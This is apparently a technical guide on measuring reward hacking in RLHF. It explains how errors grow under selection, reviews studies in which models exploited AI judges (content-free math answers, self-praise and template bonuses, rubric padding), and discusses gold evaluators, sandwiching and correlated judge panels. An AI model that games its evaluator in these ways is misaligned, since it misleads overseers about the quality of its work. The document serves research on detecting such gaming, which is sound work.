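KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-*n*, both to reach the peak and to go past it. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, which raises its KL divergence without adding any selection, while a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reward strength, β, is similarly hard to compare across reward models. Only the product of β and the reward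 matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, and a strength of 2 under one reward model may be weaker than a strength of 1 under another. Investigators should therefore compare curves only within one method and one evaluator, or use the proxy score as the common axis.

### Why an error grows

The gold score rates an answer as a whole, but an investigator usually cares about one particular error. Shapira and colleagues derived how much such an error should grow. Their idealized RLHF gives each answer a weight, *w* = e^(β*r*), and divides it by the average weight, *Z*, to rescale it.

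Let *g* be 1 for an answer that contains the error and 0 for one that doesn't. The starting error rate is the average of *g* over the starting policy's answers, written E[*g*]. After training, each answer counts in proportion to its weight, so the rate becomes E[*gw*]/*Z*. Subtracting the old rate from the new one gives

change = (E[*gw*] − E[*g*]·*Z*) / *Z*

Since *Z* is just E[*w*], the part in brackets is the covariance of *g* and *w*, which is positive when the two tend to be high together:

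change = Cov(*g*, e^(β*r*)) / *Z*

The error grows if and only if it is more common among the answers that the exponential weight boosts. Everything on the right-hand side refers to the starting policy, so the investigator can in principle predict the growth before any training by sampling answers from that policy, scoring each answer and checking it for the error.

For an error that is either present or absent, the covariance equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the average weight of wrong answers minus that of right answers, where *p* is the starting error rate. The same rule applies to best-of-*n*, with *nU*^(*n*−1) as the weight. These weights average one, so there is no need to divide by their average.

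Suppose 20% of the starting policy's answers are wrong, and the evaluator scores every wrong answer 1 and every right answer 0. At β = 1, wrong answers have weight e, or about 2.72, and right answers have weight 1, so the average weight is 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.34. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72 = 0.275. Dividing it by 1.34 shows that the share of wrong answers rises by about 20 percentage points. In best-of-4, a wrong answer wins whenever at least one of the four is wrong, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

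| Selection | Wrong answers | Rise above the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | none |
| Reward strength 1 | 40% | 20 points |
| Reward strength 2 | 65% | 45 points |
| Best-of-4 | 59% | 39 points |

How much an error's rate rises depends on where it started. With the same one-point advantage and β = 1, an error that begins at 50% gains 23 percentage points, and one that begins at 1% gains fewer than 2. The evaluator favours both errors equally, and training has multiplied the odds of each by 2.72. Errors with different starting rates are therefore easier to compare on a plot of the logarithm of the odds, which in this example rises by 1 for each unit of reward strength wherever the error began.

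Averaging over many prompts can also hide growth. Shapira and colleagues found that best-of-*n* raised sycophancy on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and lowered it on the others. These effects could cancel out in the average, so the investigator should look at groups of prompts separately.

### What growth leaves open

The formula contains the evaluator's score but not the reason for it. Suppose the wrong answers in the example leave out a warning about a drug's side effects. One group of raters notices the omission and still prefers the shorter answer, which is a sincere preference that the developer may not share. Another group has a blind spot because it doesn't know that a warning is needed. If each group gives the shorter answer one extra point, the error rises from 20% to 40% to 65% in both cases. A rising curve shows that selection acts on the error, but someone has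 to find out why the raters preferred the shorter answer to learn which kind of error it is.

A rising curve doesn't even prove that the evaluator accepted the error. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each question came with a suggestion from "another person", which was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. Every 5 training updates, they used 512 separate questions to measure how often a wrong suggestion pulled the model towards it.

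When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, the effect stayed near zero. Training never rewarded a wrong answer. But with four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, so training reinforced copying, and the model kept doing it on questions where the suggestion was wrong.

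Soubki and colleagues describe such side effects with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes under natural selection. At each training step, the change in a trait's average level has two parts:

change = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω Δ*s*]

Here *s* measures the trait in an output, and ω is the factor by which the step changed that output's probability. The first part is selection. The second covers changes in the trait score of a given output, and it is zero for any trait that can be read from the text alone, because a sycophantic sentence is sycophantic whichever checkpoint wrote it. The equation resembles Shapira and colleagues' formula, but their weight comes from the reward, whereas ω reflects what training actually did, including anything the model generalized from one question to another. In the arithmetic runs, the equation's running total came within 0.033 of the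 measured change in every condition. However, the equation accounts for changes after they happen, so it can't be used to forecast a new run.

Best-of-*n* can help identify such a side effect. If the investigator applied it to the starting policy with the arithmetic reward, it would pick a correct answer whenever the samples included one, and the selected answers would follow wrong suggestions less often. An error that grows in training but shrinks under best-of-*n* with the same evaluator probably spread by generalization, and its cause is more likely to lie in the training questions than in the evaluator's judgment.

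### Which blind spot a model finds first

An evaluator may have many blind spots, and a model usually exploits only a few of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with an AI judge as the only source of reward. Earlier work had shown that such judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematical content. Lyu and colleagues sorted these empty answers into 14 types. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each type and the judge's false-positive rate for it, which is the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepted that type of answer as correct.

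The product of the two is the type's exposure. Each training step used 256 answers, so the expected number of rewarded answers of that type per step is 256 times its exposure. If reinforcement needs a certain number of successes to start, the type with the highest exposure should reach that number first.

The original model almost never produced these answers (19 times in 174,760), so Lyu and colleagues mixed small amounts of them into an earlier round of fine-tuning. They rotated the amounts among the types from run to run, so that each type was sometimes common and sometimes rare, regardless of how the judge rated it. They counted a type as exploited if, in two consecutive checks, the share of outputs that were wrong answers of that type and were accepted by the judge was at least 5 percentage points above its level at the start of training.

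Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, which covered seven judges. In all 12, the first type that the model exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That type had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the runs and was the model's most frequent type in only 2. Lyu and colleagues then ran six further experiments with just two types each, chosen so that one was more frequent and the other had the higher false-positive rate. In one experiment, the model initially produced one type in 1.4% of its answers and the other in 1.9%, but the judge accepted the first on 90% of problems and the second on 30%. The rarer type therefore produced about 3.2 rewarded answers per step, compared with 1.4 for the other, and the model exploited the rarer one. In all six experiments, the model exploited the type with the higher exposure.

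A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict how safe it was to use in training. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges that graded the same starting policies. The judge with 97.9% accuracy accepted more empty answers than the one with 93.3%. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in one of three.

The model exploited the judge only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, it did so in 7 of the hard runs and none of the easy ones. The training method explains this difference, because the model gives eight answers to each problem and training reinforces each answer according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. On an easy problem most answers earn the reward, so an empty answer that the judge accepts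 gains little. It gains more on a hard problem, where it may be the only success in its group, and Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted exploit was worth about 2.6 times as much there. An investigator who tests only on questions the model can already answer may therefore see no growth in the error and wrongly conclude that the evaluator can't be exploited.

In six of their runs, another type of exploit rose after the first, and each time the judge accepted the later one more readily. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, the average reward is high, so only a type that the judge accepts even more often can still become more common. The curve for a single error can therefore rise and then fall because a different error has replaced it, so it helps to plot all known errors together.

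The evidence comes from one small model, known types of empty answer, and AI judges. These empty answers would not fool a person, so they exploit the AI judges and not human judgment. Multiplying how often a model makes an error by how often the evaluator accepts it should still give a useful first estimate with human raters, but nobody has shown that it predicts as well with them as with AI judges.

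### When the curve stays flat

A flat curve is weaker evidence than a rising one, because exploitation may not have started yet. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately built biases into a judge so that they knew what could be exploited. Each bias was a bonus for a particular feature, such as certain words, a fixed layout or praise of the answer's own quality. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on eight combinations of bias and task.

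The model exploited the bias in six of the eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. If the researchers had stopped at step 300, they would have seen exploitation in only three. It never appeared in the other two settings, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the rewarded feature was too rare in those tasks for the model to come across it. Exploitation began later when the feature tended to appear in worse answers. In the instruction-following task, self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones early in training, and the model began to exploit it only at step 478. The favoured words were slightly more common in good answers, and the model began to exploit them at step 116.

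*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) bears on how long the investigator should wait. The researchers trained small models from scratch on simple puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool will work. They controlled how often the training games showed a player switching tools in time. Switching was the right move, not an error, but the reward works the same way on any behaviour it favours.

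None of 90 runs learned the switch when it appeared in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer. Reinforcement learning made it even rarer, cutting the small probability the model gave it by a quarter to a half, because the usual action kept earning rewards. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had seemed impossible to discover.

Whether a run learned the switch depended on the number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt used the new action and succeeded. The researchers could compute the expected number from the starting model. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned the switch. With about 35, half did, and with about 80, nine in ten did. These figures depend on the training recipe, so an investigator can't apply them unchanged to another model, but the same kind of count would show whether a flat curve is informative. If only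 two or three rewarded examples of an error were likely in a run, the error's failure to grow is little evidence about the evaluator.

Chance also affects the result. Near the boundary, runs tended to learn the switch for all nine of the puzzle's rules or for none, and two runs with the same configuration could have opposite outcomes. A single run in which the error stays flat is therefore not enough to show that the error doesn't grow with optimization pressure.

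A model's improving skill can also hide growth in the error. Suppose a model fails to solve half of the test questions and bluffs on a fifth of those, so 10% of its answers are bluffs. After training, it fails on a fifth of the questions and bluffs on half of those. Bluffs still make up 10% of its answers, but the model is now two and a half times as likely to bluff when it can't solve a question. Evaluators can avoid this problem by including questions that no checkpoint can solve and plotting the bluff rate on those separately. Dividing bluffs by failures at each checkpoint is less reliable because later checkpoints fail on harder questions.

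The error rate also doesn't have to move in one direction as optimization pressure increases. Shapira and colleagues give a theoretical example in which a few outputs with very high scores reverse the trend. In the earlier case, wrong answers scored 1 and right answers scored 0. If one right answer in a thousand scores 5 instead, the error rate rises from 20% to 37% at β = 1 but drops to 7% at β = 2, because the exponential weighting then gives those rare answers most of the probability. Best-of-4 almost never includes one of them and has an error rate of 59%, while best-of-4,000 usually does and has an error rate of about 4%.

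An error can also decline under mild pressure but become dominant under strong pressure because a few wrong answers score extremely well. Even a survey of the raters may mislead, since Shapira and colleagues prove that raters can prefer the wrong answer in nearly every comparison while wrong answers still score lower on average, if the raters emphatically reject a few of them. The test should therefore include pressures at least as strong as those in the training that the investigator wants to judge.

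Later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in more than optimization pressure. They have also seen more questions, and may have forgotten some things or picked up habits such as copying suggestions. If the error also grows as *n* increases in best-of-*n* sampling, and as reward strength increases across copies trained for the same number of steps, selection by the evaluator is the most plausible cause.

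### Does optimization create errors or only amplify them?

Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimization amplifies biases without creating them. This holds in their formula, where an answer with zero probability stays at zero. Soubki and colleagues found the same in a simulation with a finite list of possible answers, where a trait that no answer displayed could not spread. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) also describes reinforcement learning as amplifying behaviours that a model learned in pretraining. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the three control runs without added doses showed no exploitation in 300 steps, even with the most vulnerable judge.

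But a language model gives almost every answer some probability above zero, so the claim rules out very little in practice. The product of reward strength and score advantage has to reach about 14 to raise an answer's odds from one in a million to even. Best-of-*n* would need *n* in the hundreds of thousands to have an even chance of including such an answer. Reinforcement learning can reach it more gradually, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. An answer that was out of reach at the start may be fairly common by the time training starts to reward it.

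The formula also treats each prompt separately, but real models generalize across prompts. In one of the puzzle runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on one rule during training, yet its probability of switching to it on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general skill from the other rules and applied it to this one. In the same way, a model could learn an exploit on some questions and apply it to others, where the error would be effectively new.

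The claim also takes the reward as given. If a reward model favours confident answers by accident, that preference is new, even though confident answers already existed.

The claim holds for a single selection step with a fixed evaluator, and it is a good reason to measure the starting rate carefully. It doesn't imply that a common error in a finished model was noticeable at the start, or that an error absent from a few hundred starting samples will stay absent.

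## Grading the same outputs with a better evaluator

A rising error curve shows that selection favours an error, but not whether the evaluator mistook wrong answers for right ones. To find out, an investigator can have a better "gold" evaluator grade the same outputs. The investigator saves answers to the same questions from the starting policy and several later checkpoints, and shuffles them so that graders can't tell which version wrote which. Ordinary raters, the proxy evaluator and the gold evaluator then grade the whole set. If training has exploited the proxy, the gold evaluator should reject a growing share of the answers that the proxy accepts from each later checkpoint.

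### What different gold evaluators catch

The simplest gold evaluator is a program that compares final answers with a key, so a persuasive explanation has no effect on it. But it misses bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and it can reject good answers that whoever wrote the key didn't foresee. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined such checks for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. The rule-based checks and an AI judge gave opposite verdicts on 71 of about 1,000 recorded attempts, and in a blind re-check people sided with the AI judge more often. Keys also go out of date. If a task asks who runs a company, the expected answer becomes wrong when the company appoints a new chief executive, and an investigator who trusts the key will then count a correct name as an error that fooled the proxy.

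For code, the investigator can run tests that were not used in training. These catch programs that pass the visible tests but fail on other inputs, as a model's programs could under the two-test proxy in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. They miss failures on inputs that no test covers. They also lose their value if developers use the results to choose which checkpoint to keep, because the model is then selected for passing them.

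Questions without a short answer, such as what treatment a patient needs, usually call for experts with time and sources. But a difficult case may cross several specialties, so that no single expert knows the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking specialists only which options are definitely wrong. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist strikes out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the model chose the struck option on 10% of questions, it was wrong on about 30%. This estimate is too low if specialists mostly strike out the obviously wrong options, because a model that has learned to fool people would avoid those.

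Lay raters don't become experts when they are given time and sources. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Afterwards they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, no better than GPT-4's. Ten other people who never saw an AI answer averaged 73%, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. Ten is a small group, but the result is a good reason to have graders write down their own answer before they see the model's. In another study by the same researchers, participants who first read arguments for both options did better on the questions that the model got wrong, though not overall.

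A panel of stronger AI judges costs far less than experts and can grade every checkpoint against dozens of criteria, but several judges may overlook the same mistake.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can also build the better evaluator into the experiment from the start. In sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021, a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. In the version described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, adjusting their approach until they are satisfied. Experts then check the result, ideally by comparing it with a model they have supervised themselves. The researchers revise the method and repeat the cycle. The aim is to find a supervision method that works on the first attempt, so that people could use it where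 no expert is good enough to check.

Sandwiching exposes the wrong answers that people accept even after trying to catch them. Training on the same people's verdicts could make those errors more common.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, which participants could question however they liked. Participants answered exam questions from many subjects (the MMLU benchmark) and questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which they had five minutes to consult (the QuALITY benchmark).

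| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

The researchers pooled participants' answers, weighting them by confidence. Of the pooled answers with the highest possible confidence, 19% were wrong on the exam questions and 12% on the reading.

The experiment couldn't show exploitation, because nobody trained the model on the participants' verdicts. It also used answer keys in place of experts, and participants learned the right answer after each question, which real supervisors couldn't do. Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants in each task for outperforming the model unaided, because the design requires people who need the model's help.

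Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, assisted participants were less likely to be right when they had more than one exchange with the model. Much of their advantage may have come from answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and it involves little skill at spotting the model's mistakes.

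*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) follows the design more closely. Non-expert users guide a model as it writes a software requirements document, and an expert who took no part in the writing evaluates the document.

### Splitting the gap between the proxy and the truth

When a proxy overrates a model, it may be misjudging what people would accept, or people may be accepting answers that are wrong. Collecting verdicts from ordinary raters separates the two:

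proxy score − truth = (proxy score − human verdict) + (human verdict − truth)

All three quantities have to be on the same scale, such as the share of answers accepted. The human verdict should come from the kind of rater whose judgment is in question, working under the usual time limit. In practice, the gold evaluator's verdict has to stand in for the truth. Here is an invented example:

| | Before training | After training |
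|---|---|---|
| Proxy accepts | 50% | 80% |
| Raters accept | 48% | 60% |
| Actually right | 40% | 42% |
| Proxy minus raters | 2 points | 20 points |
| Raters minus truth | 8 points | 18 points |

The total gap grew by 28 points, from 10 to 38. Answers that score well on the proxy but not with human raters account for 18 of those points. The other 10 come from growth in the gap between raters and truth, and only they could be evidence that training exploited human judgment. That gap was already 8 points at the start, which may be due to inherited errors that raters accept because they share them.

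Even those 10 points may not all be new wrong acceptances, because the gap between the share of answers raters accept and the share that are correct equals the share they wrongly accept minus the share they wrongly reject. Suppose that before training, raters wrongly accepted 14% of all answers and wrongly rejected 6%, which gives the 8 points. After training, the model writes more clearly, and raters wrongly accept 18% and wrongly reject none. The gap has grown by 10 points, but wrong acceptances have grown by only 4. The investigator should therefore count wrong acceptances separately instead of relying on the difference between two averages.

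Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curves show the gap between the proxy and simulated people. The 2026 studies described below use stronger AI judges as the reference and have no ordinary raters, so they also show how training exploits an automatic evaluator. Measuring the gap between people and the truth requires human raters, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment on reading comprehension and programming.

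### How often newly earned credit is wrong

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model's apparent improvement a better evaluator would reject. Each training prompt comes with a rubric, a list of criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They checked the judges against the majority verdict of a reference panel. On the starting model's answers, the weak judge wrongly marked about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all scientific criteria as met, compared with about 5% in both fields for the strong judge.

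The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had no influence on training. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They calculated what share of this new credit all three panel members rejected, weighting each criterion by its importance in the rubric. Counting only new credit leaves out errors that the judge was already crediting.

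Under the weak judge, the wrongly credited share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with the weak judge on the medical questions, showed about the same rise as the smaller model.

The share of new credit that is false can rise without the judge making more mistakes. Suppose a model at an early checkpoint gains credit for 15 criteria it meets and 10 it doesn't, so 40% of its new credit is false. Later it has little left to learn, and gains credit for only 5 more criteria it meets and another 10 it doesn't. The share is now 67%, although the number of false credits is the same. The strong-judge runs don't rule this out, because those models were still making genuine progress at the end.

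The total scores are better evidence that the model exploited the weak judge. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

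The researchers also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36%, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for a claim without the explanation the criterion required. In the other 29%, it gave credit for a related idea or for merely being on topic. These proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for the two judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes. A hurried person could easily make the same mistakes, so answers that exploit these judges might also fool people. The study had no human raters to test this.

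Running three extra judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable the same model found those answers without the rubric. This difference shrank as the model learned to meet the criteria without being shown them. Within each run, the shrinkage tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. A developer can use this measure to detect when real progress has stopped, but not to identify which wrong answers the judge is accepting.

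### Bad judging or a bad rubric

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something that matters. To detect this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three AI models compare the starting model's answers with the trained model's, both with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but favoured the starting model on 78.4% without it.

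After training, the model's answers were more complete (up 1.07 on a 7-point scale) but less accurate (down 0.85), less relevant (down 1.10) and much less concise (down 2.91). Overall quality fell by 1.02. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, and less than 9% was on criteria that penalized errors or unwanted content. The answers also nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims.

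The judges' instructions may have exaggerated this reversal. Even without a rubric, the judges had to pay special attention to factual correctness and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer the rubrics encouraged. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to penalties, overall quality fell by only 0.24.

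The distinction also matters with human raters. If their instructions reward coverage and never mention accuracy, a model may learn to write long, unreliable answers without fooling anyone. Experts who regraded the answers under the same instructions would agree with the original ratings. The investigator therefore needs a second regrading, in which experts use their own judgment to decide which answer is better. If the answers do poorly only in the second regrading, the developer should rewrite the instructions before looking for better raters.

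### When the mix of wrong answers changes

Suppose raters see 400 wrong answers before training. Half contain an obvious mistake, and raters accept 10% of those. The other half contain a subtle mistake, and raters accept 50% of those. In total they accept 20 + 100 = 120 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 30%. Training then teaches the model to correctly answer every question on which it had made an obvious mistake, and changes nothing else. Only the 200 subtle errors remain, and raters still accept 100 of them. The false-positive rate has risen to 50%, although no answer has become more deceptive and raters accept 20 fewer wrong answers.

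| | Wrong answers | Accepted | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, obvious mistakes | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Before, subtle mistakes | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Before, all | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| After, subtle mistakes only | 200 | 100 | 50% |

The solution is to compare only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Different raters grade the two sets of answers, so that nobody sees a question twice. In this example, raters accept 50% of the wrong answers both times, so the apparent growth disappears. A rise from 50% to 65% on these questions would have meant that the wrong answers had become harder to reject. It is best to sample several answers to each question, because a single answer may be unusually good or bad.

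Matching the answers on confidence or polish as well would be a mistake. Training may have made wrong answers more convincing by changing those features, and matching on them would then remove the effect the investigator is looking for.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran into a similar problem in their data. When they pooled all prompts and checkpoints, answers that met more of the rubric seemed to contain as many false claims as other answers, or fewer. Hard prompts had produced both low rubric scores and many errors, which hid the relationship within each prompt. Once they subtracted each prompt's average, they found that as the model came to meet more of the rubric on a given prompt, its answers tended to contain more false claims.

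In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also compared answers prompt by prompt. They trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images, in some runs with a reward that strongly favoured refusing. A larger model judged which outputs exploited the reward. They calculated the share of these outputs among all answers and among answers that earned more reward than the starting model's answer to the same prompt. The share was higher in the second group for several combinations of reward and model size, and they concluded that training was creating failures, not just preserving existing ones.

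This comparison shows that gains in reward went disproportionately to bad answers, but it doesn't quite show that the failures were new. If the starting model had also wrongly refused a question, but in a format that earned less reward, the trained model's refusal would still count as a newly rewarded failure. To isolate the failures that training created, the comparison would also have to be limited to questions the starting model answered well.

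### Can a judge with a fixed bias make the scores diverge?

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) used two judges to track an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model during training. The proxy judge, GPT-4o-mini, provided the training reward. The gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs about 20 times as much and graded answers to a separate set of questions every 20 steps. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to as much as 44 points. On scientific questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

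Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their gold judge isn't ground truth, so they base their conclusion on the divergence between the curves, not the size of the gap. They argue that a fixed bias in the judge would shift its whole curve up or down by the same amount, which can't make one curve fall while the other rises.

The argument holds if the judge adds the same number of points to every answer, but real biases usually depend on the answer. If a judge gives a bonus for a certain style, the average bias is the bonus multiplied by the share of answers in that style. Training can change that share, and therefore the average bias, while the judge's rule stays the same.

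In Wang and colleagues' experiments with deliberately biased judges, the bonus for a feature such as self-praise stayed the same throughout. Wherever the model learned to exploit the bonus, the proxy score rose while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

In that case, the proxy was biased, and the divergence correctly signaled a problem. A bias in the gold judge can cause a false alarm. Suppose true quality rises from 50 to 55 points during training, while the share of answers that follow a rigid template rises from 10% to 90%. The proxy adds 20 points to each answer that follows the template, and the gold judge subtracts 20.

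| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 50 | 55 |
| Share of answers using the template | 10% | 90% |
| Proxy score | 52 | 73 |
| Gold score | 48 | 37 |

The gold score falls by 11 points while the answers get better. Neither judge has changed its standards.

Yang and colleagues recognize this limit and give further evidence that their models actually got worse. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a scientific question hit the length limit. The researchers also trained a second model with a random half of the criteria left out of the reward at each step, which makes any single trick less reliable. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini credited the first and second models with almost the same share of criteria on the scientific questions, 89.5% and 88.3%, but the gold judge credited them with 46.0%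 and 53.4%. A constant bias would affect both models equally, so it can't explain the difference. A bias against templates still could, because the second model's answers were more varied.

A more direct check is to rewrite a sample of early and late answers in a common style without changing their claims, then grade them again. If the gold score still falls, style alone doesn't explain the decline. If the decline disappears, the investigator should ask experts whether the original style made the answers less useful, since padding can be a real fault.

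### Gold evaluators that share the error

A gold evaluator can also miss exploitation if it makes the same mistake as the proxy. A panel of AI judges would do so if it had learned the coughing story from the web. Wang and colleagues may have encountered something similar. Their model trained on instruction-following with the bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on a separate test of instruction-following, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to compare answers, with 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that this judge also favors some of the habits their models learned.

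Adding judges helps less than one might expect. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong together. The best single judge did as well as the panel or better, apart from a negligible 0.2-point difference on one dataset.

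Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the judges' shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable but less popular readings. But differences in how much people disagreed explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

Using judges from different model families reduces the overlap in their errors in some tasks. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, and 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that family, prompt style and training seed didn't explain their shared errors in any simple way. Drawing judges from several companies is a sensible precaution, but they can still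 make the same errors.

The overlap may be worse when the gold evaluator and the trained model belong to the same family. Yao and colleagues used a larger Qwen3-VL model as the oracle to judge smaller Qwen3-VL models. If the family tends to misread certain images, the oracle will approve answers that rest on the same misreading. With the reward that favoured refusals, the oracle classed 42.6% of the smallest trained model's outputs as exploiting the reward, compared with 18.3% of the largest's. Some of that drop could be because the larger models' mistakes resembled the oracle's. A judge from another family, or human verdicts, would help to test this.

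Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and scientific experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or not met. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives equal weight to the two verdicts. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. The weak training judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, but the strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, about as high as the panel. The experts' labels therefore give little reason to think that the panel was usually right when it rejected 15% to 28% of the new credit under the strong judge. The case against the weak judge is stronger, because its scores were lower and its disagreement with the panel grew.

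The answers in that check came from older GPT-4 models, which had not been optimized against either training judge. A panel can agree with experts on ordinary answers and still be fooled by the unusual ones that training produces. Similarly, judge accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. The experts therefore need to evaluate outputs from late in training.

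Even when expert time is scarce, the investigator should reserve some of it for a random sample of answers that both the proxy and the gold panel accepted, from before and after training. Cases where the two disagree, like those in Wan and colleagues' blind re-check, show which is more often right, but they can't reveal an error that both accept. If, on matched questions, the experts reject a larger share of the accepted answers after training than before, the optimized model is exploiting a weakness that the proxy and the gold panel share.

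## Checking that the model could have been right

Regrading can show that people accept more wrong answers after training, but not whether the model could have answered correctly. A model that can't answer correctly can still earn reward by being convincing. Before blaming the evaluator, an investigator should confirm that the model had the information and skill to answer correctly, and that the evaluator had enough information to recognize a correct answer.

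Suppose a model answers two-option questions about a story, and the evaluator gives 1 point for the right option and up to 0.3 points for a persuasive argument. A model that sees the story but starts out guessing can gain 0.5 points on average by learning to answer correctly. If the model never sees the story, its accuracy stays at 50%, so training will only make its arguments more convincing, for a gain of at most 0.3 points. This looks like exploitation of a bad evaluator, even though the evaluator gives correctness more than three times the weight of persuasion. The mathematics experiments by Lyu and colleagues fit this pattern, since their model exploited the judge only on problems it could rarely solve.

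Selection still produced the bluffing in this example, and the bluffing can still mislead people. But the developer may be able to stop it by supplying the story, without changing the evaluator.

### Testing information and skill

The investigator needs the exact text that the model received in training, after any shortening or reformatting, rather than the original dataset. A careful person or a stronger model then reads a sample of these inputs and decides whether each one contains enough information to determine the answer. The evaluator's inputs need the same check. If an expert with unlimited time can't tell right answers from wrong ones using only what the evaluator saw, the reward can't have reliably favoured correct answers.

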